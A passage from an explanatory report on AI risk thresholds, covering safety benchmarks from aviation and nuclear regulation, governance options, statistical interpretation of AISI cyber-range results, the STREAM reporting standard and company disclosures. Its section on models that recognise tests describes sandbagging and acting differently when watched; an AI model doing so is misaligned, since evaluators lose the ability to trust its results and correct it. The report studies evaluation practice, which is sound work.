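| Britain's Health and Safety Executive, 2001 | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Intolerable above 1 in 1,000 |
| Britain's Health and Safety Executive, 2001 | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | Intolerable above 1 in 10,000 |
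| Britain's Health and Safety Executive, 2001 | An accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

The aviation figure comes from the accident record. Aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity and divided the allowance equally:

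10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The 100 was an arbitrary round number, according to the guidance material. Engineers still use the result because they can test components against it and compare the total with actual crashes. The regulation only requires such failures to be "extremely improbable", and the number is in the guidance, which is easier to revise.

The nuclear goals start from the risks people already live with. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, and 0.1 percent of that is one in 2 million. No plant could demonstrate such a low rate from its own record. The commission therefore also uses a target for core damage, which engineers can calculate. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, or roughly once a century across about 100 reactors. Larch took the same step from a limit on harm to a more practical target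 when it turned its $10 million limit into a tripling of novices' success.

Britain's regulator added a middle band between intolerable and broadly acceptable risk. It regards a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Within the middle band, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Schuett and colleagues found fairly strong support for applying this principle to AI (0.90). Unlike a single threshold, it would require a company to keep improving its safeguards after getting under the limit.

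The British limit on large accidents and SB 53 both use a figure of about 50 people, but only the British limit sets a maximum frequency. If California adopted the same frequency, a developer would have to show that its models had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of contributing to such an incident. No developer could show that today. Ten developers exactly at the limit would together create a risk of about 1 in 500 a year.

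The method carries over to AI better than the numbers do. A public body can state how much harm is tolerable, give its reasons, and let engineers turn the limit into something measurable. But the numbers depend on conditions that frontier AI lacks. Aircraft of one type behave much alike for decades and leave a long accident record, while AI models change every few months and have many uses. Unlike faults in a wing, fraudsters adapt to checks by trying another route when one is blocked. Regulators also know whom to consult about a reactor, because the people at risk mostly live near it.

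Some participants in Paris objected that the nuclear industry was also young when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair argument for starting early, but the American goals came nearly thirty years after the country's first commercial nuclear plant and seven years after the Three Mile Island accident. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* recommends setting interim limits and committing to revise them, arguing that reasonable but imperfect limits protect the public better than waiting. This could work if the limits are simple enough to apply despite poor data. One example is a rule against releasing a model without extra safeguards if it completes a simulated network attack. A one-in-a-billion rule would need better data.

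### Letting companies decide and governments check

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, argues for leaving risk management to the companies for now because they hold much of the relevant expertise. Public bodies would have the power to check what the companies disclose. The report describes SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation.

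The best argument for this approach is speed. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and few legislatures could amend a law twice in that time. A statute that named Cybench as the official test of hacking ability in late 2025 would have been out of date by the following summer.

When companies set their own thresholds, governments are limited in what they can verify. An inspector can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but not whether the threshold was too high. If a company has no threshold for a danger, as with Anthropic and cyberattacks, the inspector has nothing to compare the results with. A company that can revise its thresholds quickly can also do so to lower its standards as easily as to reflect what it has learned.

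Even the checking may be less independent than it sounds, because few people understand the technology. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves suggest that regulators and companies will hire from the same small group, though they are not evidence of bias in the report.

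### Letting governments set the levels

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Unlike a company's board, a government that accepts too much risk on the public's behalf can be voted out.

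The committee also points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. Suppose the institute examined Larch 4 and put the chance of a large fraud at 6 percent instead of 2, which would take the expected loss over Larch's $10 million limit. Larch could still release the model. Even if the two agreed on 2 percent, the bank's customers would have had no say in the limit.

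An earlier British plan would have dealt with only part of this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that ministers intended to make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding. That would have stopped a company from ignoring its own thresholds, but the company would still have written them. The committee found in November 2026 that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. Burnham called for "a new conversation about AI" and set out principles for AI safety. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that many of these principles were already in the committee's report. Britain also has limited reach, since companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

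The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is more specific. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to models and facilities, much as bank and nuclear inspectors do.

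The proposal bases its levels on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Anthropic also based its first policy on biosafety levels, but it has since stopped setting detailed levels in advance. Under the proposal, agencies with less access to the models would have to set such levels in six months. They could not copy the nuclear method directly, because an inspector can classify a nuclear facility by the kind and quantity of radioactive material in it, and nobody knows how to measure a model's danger so simply.

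This is a serious objection to writing precise levels into law, but a weaker one to giving government authority over them. A legislature could define the tolerable harm broadly and have an agency set out the tests in guidance, as aviation regulators do with "extremely improbable". The examiners would help because they would see how the tests perform before the agency next revised them.

China has moved partly in this direction. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework has an appendix on principles for grading AI risks.

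Several large developers now ask for more government control. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for official safety standards and mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for limits on AI systems that carry out AI research, which would tighten as the systems become more capable and work with less supervision. It asks legislators to establish powers in advance, up to restricting access to computing, in case some capabilities become too consequential for private companies to control alone. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for harmonised rules on transparency and for public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment.

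### A shared minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor with one agreed way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Outsiders could start comparing companies right away, and a regulator with powers to audit and punish could enforce the floor later. The floor has a practical advantage over a full set of government levels because it needs agreement only on the point below which no developer should go.

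A shared minimum threshold is possible sooner for some dangers than for others. Anterola and colleagues give no number for biological weapons. For cyberattacks, they find that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, so a shared minimum is achievable. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

If companies choose the floor together, they will tend to settle on what the least cautious of them can accept. Anterola and colleagues partly accept this by building their floor for automated research from limits that companies had already published. Companies may also come to treat the floor as enough, and one that spends more on safety than it requires would find the cost harder to justify to investors. A floor therefore works best when combined with something like the British duty to keep reducing risk beyond what the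 floor requires.

### Whether the rules would favour the largest companies

When leading companies ask for regulation, critics suspect they want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it. The committee thought that without more competition and transparency, a few firms could quickly consolidate control of the market.

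Safety rules could favor large developers in at least two ways. First, safety testing has a large fixed cost. If a full set of trials, filters and audits cost a hypothetical $30 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.3 percent of it, while one with $100 million would spend 30 percent. Second, large companies may supply the content of the rules. Microsoft wants governments to build on emerging industry practices while keeping authority over the requirements. That would save years of work, but the standard would then suit developers that already run their models on their own servers and check their customers. A company that competes by publishing its models' weights could not comply in the same way.

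Rules on published model weights are the hardest case because they have a good safety reason behind them but would also remove some of the cheapest competition that the largest companies face. Nobody can recall a published model, and the Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for such releases. In the OECD's survey, private-sector respondents leaned against separate thresholds for open models (−0.42) while other respondents leaned in favour (0.52), so business as a whole was not pushing for them in 2024.

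The suspicion that large developers shape rules to their advantage is a reason to examine who benefits from each rule, but it does not show that a particular threshold is wrong. Mandatory testing before release would delay the largest developers most often, because they build most of the qualifying models. But a licence would protect them if only companies with large compliance departments could obtain it.

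Legislators have tried to limit the burden by exempting small developers, through California's revenue test and the compute figures. Anthropic also recommends sparing them unnecessary compliance work. But the harm a model can do does not depend on its developer's revenue, and as training gets cheaper, an exempt company could build a model that would have alarmed regulators a few years earlier. Publicly funded testing would be better than a wider exemption, because a small developer could have its model checked against the same threshold as everyone else's without building a testing department.

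## How evaluation results are judged against a threshold and written up

Somebody has to decide from test results whether a model has crossed a threshold. The tests rarely measure exactly what the threshold describes, and a low score can have many causes other than a weak model. Developers therefore rely on judgment, which outsiders can check only if the report explains how the tests worked.

### From test result to finding

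In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues later chose as their main cyber indicator. The model solved 73 percent of AISI's hardest hacking puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests only one skill, and a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, so the simulated network was a better test of whether the model could carry out an attack alone.

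Staff told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it 100 million tokens per run. For comparison, they estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps. (This is the average that Anterola and colleagues list beside a newer version's six completions.)

AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access. AISI would not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems, because the simulated network has no defenders or defensive software and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

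A developer still has to relate that conclusion to a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold, for instance, covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which excludes undefended networks. Someone who knows real networks has to judge how often the model would succeed against a working security team, because repeating the test on an undefended network can't show this.

It helps if the developer writes down before testing what result would count as crossing the threshold. Anterola and colleagues proposed their cut-off for this test in July, after the first models had completed it. Readers can suspect that a cut-off chosen that late was picked to put a particular model above or below it.

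### Drawing out what a model can do

A developer wants to know what a determined criminal could get out of a model, but ordinary use may reveal much less. Testers call the work of closing this gap elicitation. One good practice the Frontier Model Forum lists is keeping a test-only version of the model with most of its refusals removed, as Larch did for its trial. Developers may also give this version extra training in the dangerous skill.

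When a model fails a task, the testers have to find out why. The cause may be a bad prompt or a broken tool, which they can fix. It may also be a weakness that some attackers could work around in some settings, or a real limit on the model's ability. The Forum advises developers to distinguish these causes, since only a real limit is reassuring.

A model may also fail because it runs out of computing budget. AISI normally caps its hacking puzzles at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models from different years. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, but not the sixth. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, according to a footnote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

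*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect across seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. The models had 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, could submit answers repeatedly, and summarised their earlier work when a transcript grew too long. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on several benchmarks, including the cyber tests and a set of research-level mathematics problems, but improved much less on some others. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can increasingly understate what the best models can do. The researchers want developers to publish a curve of performance against computing budget instead of a single score.

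In half of the runs outside cybersecurity, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. Whether a test should do this depends on the threat model. Larch's gang of fraudsters finds out immediately whether a password works, so feedback would be realistic in that test. The same feedback would exaggerate the danger in a task where mistakes stay hidden for weeks.

The token budget should also match what the attacker could spend. One run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A hobbyist could afford several such runs, and a ransomware gang thousands. AISI found that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even a test with this budget probably understates what a moderately funded criminal could achieve.

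### Baselines and cut-offs

Developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts. If a novice using the model does clearly worse than an expert at a task needed to cause serious harm, the developer can argue that the task is still an obstacle. This argument assumes that people well below expert level could not cause such harm, so its strength depends on how sound the threat model is.

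The experts also need enough time and motivation. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, that experts with too little of either will score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In one of their invented examples of good practice, a developer pays each expert $200 an hour, with a bonus for high scores.

In another of their examples, a developer sets a cut-off of 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, because that is the average score of science undergraduates. It registers in advance that a score below 60 would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60 or more would be only weak evidence that the model has that skill, and would lead to further tests. The two results carry different weight because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping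 with real laboratory work.

The best models have now passed cut-offs based on expert scores. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 during one week in April 2026, with the biological content filters off. The model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. Its results on longer practical tasks were also strong but less conclusive. A developer can no longer use the expert scores to rule anything out, but a model's higher score does not show that it would help a novice in a laboratory.

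Trials with volunteers come closer to answering that, but a trial large enough to be reliable costs millions and tests a model that its developer will soon replace. The blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* relays a suggestion from Jasper Götting, lead author of a widely used virology benchmark. Researchers running a trial would record in detail how participants used the model, then match their successes and failures to benchmark tasks. Developers could then use the tasks that best predicted success as a cheap substitute for new trials when testing later models. This would work only if those tasks also predicted success with models that work quite differently from the one in the trial.

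### What a few runs can show

A model that succeeds in three of ten runs could have a true success rate well above or below 30 percent. The true rate is the share of runs that would succeed if there were very many.

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Anterola and colleagues use the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which for two successes in ten attempts runs from about 0.03 to 0.56. A model with a true rate at the lower end would succeed two or more times in only 2.5 percent of such tests, and a model at the upper end would succeed two or fewer times in only 2.5 percent.

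With no successes the lower end is zero, and the upper end is easy to calculate. A model with true rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) = 0.31

A model that failed every run could therefore have a true success rate of up to 31 percent. The table below applies the same method to results on The Last Ones.

| Model | Complete runs | Exact 95% interval |
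|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.003 to 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 |

Axios reported the first GPT-5.5 result in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and AISI gave the higher figure in its later update. The change would not matter under Anterola and colleagues' rule, but it would under a slightly stricter rule that required a company to act once the lower end of the interval passed 5 percent. Under that rule, three successes would require action but two would not.

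The intervals are too wide to rank the models with any confidence. Mythos Preview went from three completions to six between versions, but an exact test gives a 37 percent chance of a gap at least that large between two equally capable models. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, and this is better evidence of improvement.

Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5 percent for several models that never finished. Ten failures are too few to support that figure, because a developer would need 72 runs without a success to bring the upper end of the confidence interval below 5 percent. The evidence is weaker still for Claude Opus 4.5, which they list with no completions in 15 runs. AISI's notes show that only five of those runs had the full 100 million tokens, and five failures are consistent with a true success rate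 of up to 52 percent at that budget.

Cost doesn't explain such small samples, since 72 runs at $85 each would cost about $6,100 in computing, far less than a trial with volunteers. But extra runs would only reduce the uncertainty about this one network. Testers need more networks to learn whether a model can attack others, which is why AISI treats its results here as weaker evidence than those from its larger set of puzzles.

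### A rule that fires on one success

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a model crosses when the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. A single success is enough to cross it, however many failures there are, because a model with a true rate of zero could never succeed. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is 0.0025.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs and averaged 17 steps, and the two institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended systems. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. The rule would apply to Kimi K3 but not to Opus 4.6, although their results are nearly the same and the difference may well be luck.

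The number of runs also affects the outcome. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent has a 40 percent chance of finishing at least once in ten runs, and more than a 97 percent chance in 72. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could do fewer runs. Fixing the number in advance, as the rule requires, stops a company from quitting early, but someone other than the company should choose the number.

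One success is still a sensible trigger if people understand it to mean "act as soon as the model has been seen to do this". That rule is cautious and easy to check, and the confidence interval only makes it look statistically protected.

Most thresholds set a limit above zero, so the company has to decide whether to require evidence that the result is above the limit or evidence that it is below. Larch set its threshold at a tripling of novices' success rate and measured a ratio of 3.6, from 18 successes against five. With 30 people in each group, the approximate 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 8.4. Larch does nothing if its rule is to act only when the whole interval lies above 3, but it adds safeguards if its rule is to act unless the whole interval lies below 3. The second rule suits severe harms better, but under it a developer that runs a small trial will usually have to add safeguards,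 because the wide interval will rarely fall completely below the limit.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A tester can show that a model can do something by finding one method that works, but showing that it cannot requires arguing that no method available to an attacker would work, including prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet. A small sample makes this harder. When Larch repeated its trial with safeguards on, six volunteers succeeded, against five with only a search engine. The ratio is only 1.2, but its interval extends to 3.5, so the trial does not rule out a tripling of the success rate even with the safeguards working.

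A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems and had no proper chance to show what it could do with the industrial ones. A conclusion in April that the model could not attack industrial systems would have been out of date by May, when AISI reported that the newer version had completed the attack in three of ten runs.

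Evaluators may not be able to tell why a model failed, even from a detailed record. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of a hacking test called The Last Ones, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. An attacker could fix the second problem by giving the model some human direction.

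Developers can most convincingly rule out a capability by showing that the model fails an easy test. If a model cannot answer basic questions about a procedure, it is unlikely to guide someone through it. Developers could readily make this argument about 2023 models, but today's best models pass the easy tests, and failing a hard one is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model that fails a test alone might still be dangerous when combined with another model that is strong where it is weak.

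For borderline cases, the Forum advises developers to include more models in further testing than necessary, since missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. Developers can also report that they could not rule out a capability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. That wording is more informative than a plain "not reached", which could mean either that the model did badly on demanding tests or that the tests were poor.

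Successful results are also limited as evidence. CAISI notes that The Last Ones contains a route put there for the attacker to find, whereas a real network may have none. Finishing it proves only that the model can carry out a long attack when a route exists.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test, perhaps because the task is unusually tidy or involves an obviously invented company, might behave differently from how it would in real use. It might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

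If a model sandbags, or deliberately fails a capability test, its low score is almost worthless as evidence that it lacks the capability. In that case, 72 failures in a row are no better evidence than one, and the confidence interval will be narrow and wrong. A high score is safer to rely on because a model cannot fake a completed attack. In tests of a model's conduct, good results are harder to trust because a model would also behave well if it knew that testers were watching.

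The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a low score comes from refusals or deliberate underperformance, and treating very uneven results on similar tasks as a warning of a problem with the test. Extra training in the skill can also reveal hidden ability, since a model that suddenly does well after a little training probably had much of the ability already. But none of these checks can prove that a model is hiding nothing. Anthropic's claim in its August risk report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities is therefore a judgment, and all its reassuring capability results depend on it.

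### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) in August 2025 to make such judgments easier to check. Its eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, because there was more agreement about thresholds in that field than in most others. It has 28 criteria in six categories.

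| Category | Criteria | What a full entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The actor and scenario, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, which safeguards were on, and the prompts, tools and token limits |
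| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were, their scores, time and incentives, or the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

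Each criterion earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting a fuller one. For uncertainty, a developer meets the minimum by giving a confidence interval, and earns full credit by also stating the number of runs and printing the figures clearly. All of this information must be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, because most readers will never look it up.

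Some of STREAM's criteria address problems that an ordinary reader would not think of. For example, an AI model that grades another model's answers may favour models from its own family, so STREAM asks whether anyone compared the automated grades with those of human experts. It also asks how long the safety staff had with the results before release, since companies have sometimes allowed only days.

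The paper's invented results show why test conditions matter. A model averages 47.3 percent under standard conditions and 52.6 percent with better supporting software. It reaches 63.7 percent when it also has more computing time and the best of five answers is counted. Under the 60 percent cut-off from the troubleshooting example, the first two scores would rule out the dangerous ability but the third would not, so a developer that published only the first would mislead readers even though the figure was accurate.

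When some details are too dangerous to publish, a company can still earn credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. It can publish sample questions with the sensitive parts blacked out.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A company could describe a useless test perfectly and score full marks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. But a report that scores highly does give other people enough information to notice that a test is useless.

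### Three model reports compared with the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to reports from that spring. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests separately and then resolved their differences with the third, but only one made the first assessment of Google's report. They sent their grades to the companies for comment.

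Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, and Reed and colleagues counted 23 in their totals. At least one report met 16 of these in part or in full for some test, and eight were fully met somewhere. But no company came close to that on a single test:

- OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk.
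- Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test.
- Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19.

Companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying each other. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals.

Leaving out human scores changed how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro looked in Google's report. The report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six benchmarks, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology result is less certain because they had to compare the model's score on an easier version of the test with experts' scores on a harder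 one.

The format of the same test hid an improvement in OpenAI's models. On the version with one correct answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggested no progress. After OpenAI's report came out, SecureBio, which designed the test, recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

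None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria, even in part. Reed and colleagues considered the most notable omissions to be sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

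Anthropic published cut-offs for individual tests, and OpenAI had indicative ones internally, but neither explained what combination of results would have put its model in a higher risk category. Of the gaps in their reporting, this one matters most for thresholds, because a reader can't tell whether a company would have reached the same finding whatever the scores were. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may want to weigh the evidence as a whole, but suggest that they publicly register an indicative set of results beforehand, which would not bind them if new information changed their interpretation.

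The reports predate STREAM, so the grades reflect what companies did without a checklist. The grades probably also overstate how well the industry reports, because Reed and colleagues left out companies whose reports contained too little to assess. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### What eight companies disclosed

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, made a broader and less detailed comparison of which dangerous capability tests eight companies had disclosed for their leading models.

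| Company and model | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biological tests, baselines and cut-offs | Tests and scores, but no formal threshold | Tests, baselines and scores | Wide range of tests, some by outsiders |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tests and baselines, model treated as High | Tests and scores | Tests, baselines and scores | Tests for deception and sandbagging |
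| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tests, below the alert threshold | Tests, alert threshold crossed | Tests, critical levels not reached | Tests, with methods in a separate paper |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned without details | Scope and general approach | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Benchmark scores, no risk level | Benchmark scores, no risk level | Not mentioned | Benchmarks for deception and persuasion |
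| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Not mentioned" means only that the institute found no disclosure, since a company may test a model and publish nothing about it. Z.ai said it ran its final safety tests on the version it released, but didn't say what it tested for.

Meta and xAI left out different information that readers need to judge evaluation results. Meta said that experts had assessed whether Llama 4 could help people attack with biological or chemical weapons, but gave no methods or results. Grok 4's report gave scores on named benchmarks but no threshold to compare them with. Readers could compare those scores with other models' scores, but could not tell whether xAI considered them acceptable.

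Some findings fall between "reached" and "not reached". In Google DeepMind's cyber entry, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping attackers but stayed below the critical level. Because the company published both results, outsiders had some warning that a later model might reach that level.

Only the top three companies in the table disclosed tests in all four areas. They were also the ones that looked for signs that a model might mislead its testers. Anthropic examined its model's internal workings for evidence that it recognised when it was being tested, OpenAI tested for sandbagging, and Google DeepMind tested for stealth and situational awareness.

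A broad comparison like this can give a company too much credit, because a report that includes some baselines may still omit the one a reader needs. The institute recorded human and expert baselines among the details that Google DeepMind disclosed for biological risks. Reed and colleagues checked the same model's report one benchmark at a time and found comparisons only with other Gemini models. The two groups may have used different versions of the report or counted different tests.

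## What laws and voluntary frameworks require to be published

The eight companies that the Future of Life Institute compared in November 2025 could choose how much to publish about their tests without risking a fine. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Before either date, developers could report voluntarily through a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7.

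### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was following their code of conduct. After a pilot in 2024, the OECD opened the questionnaire on 7 February 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that a participating organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the three companies for which the institute found no disclosures, could not have reported this way.

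The number of reports grew slowly. The OECD published 19 in spring 2025 and had 20 by June. The total reached 25 by May 2026, according to an applicant guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). Nine of the 25 organisations were Japanese and seven were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta and xAI were not among the 25.

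The rules require little of participants. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the original form takes three or four hours, enough to summarise existing policies but not to write up a trial with volunteers. It also tells organisations to leave out confidential data. Organisations must answer every question and attest that their answers are accurate, and the OECD then publishes them in full.

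According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff check that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance of its answers. They may ask for supporting material that stays private, and they can remove an organisation from the list if its answers prove inaccurate. Being on the list does not certify that an organisation follows the code.

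### What the first version asked

The original form had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, and none used the words "threshold" or "threat model". These questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* came closest:

- 1a: how the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks".
- 1c: how it tests a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage".
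- 1e: whether it uses "risk evaluation metrics" and, if so, "with what caveats".
- 2b: "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?"
- 3a: which evaluation and red-teaming results it makes public elsewhere.

Larch could have reported all its work on fraud to the OECD. The $10 million limit and the gang with the fake security desk would go under 1a, and the volunteer trial under 1c. The ratio of 3.6 would go under 1e, with a warning about the small sample, and the decision to add safeguards under 2b. But the OECD would also have accepted a statement that Larch tests its models thoroughly and acts on the results.

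### Two companies' answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on 15 April 2025. Bogen and colleagues counted 30 pages in OpenAI's report and 10 in Anthropic's.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 1a by summarising when its High and Critical levels call for safeguards, but does not describe the abilities that would put a model at either level. It also says OpenAI compares risks with "defined risk thresholds" and sorts them into acceptable risks, risks that need mitigation and unacceptable risks, but gives no figure for any of these thresholds.

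The numbers in OpenAI's answer about testing measure effort rather than findings. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. Readers have to follow a link to the system card to learn what the testers found. OpenAI gives more information about caveats, warning that risk scores may need fresh validation as a system changes and that a risk acceptable in one product may be high in another.

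Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers nearly every question by naming a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Anthropic only refers to the hub for how it classifies risks, how it tests models and how the tests affect its actions. For evaluation results, it refers to the hub's link to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card.

A reader may learn more by following Anthropic's references than from OpenAI's 30 pages, because system cards contain test results. But Anthropic can edit its hub at any time, so someone who opens the 2025 report later may not see the material it referred to in 2025. Neither company's answers on risk and testing include a threat model or a score on a dangerous-capability test.

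### What analysts learned from the reports

The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* by Perset and Fialho Esposito, in September 2025. It covered 20 reports. The OECD's website now describes it as an analysis of 25, but the other five came in later.

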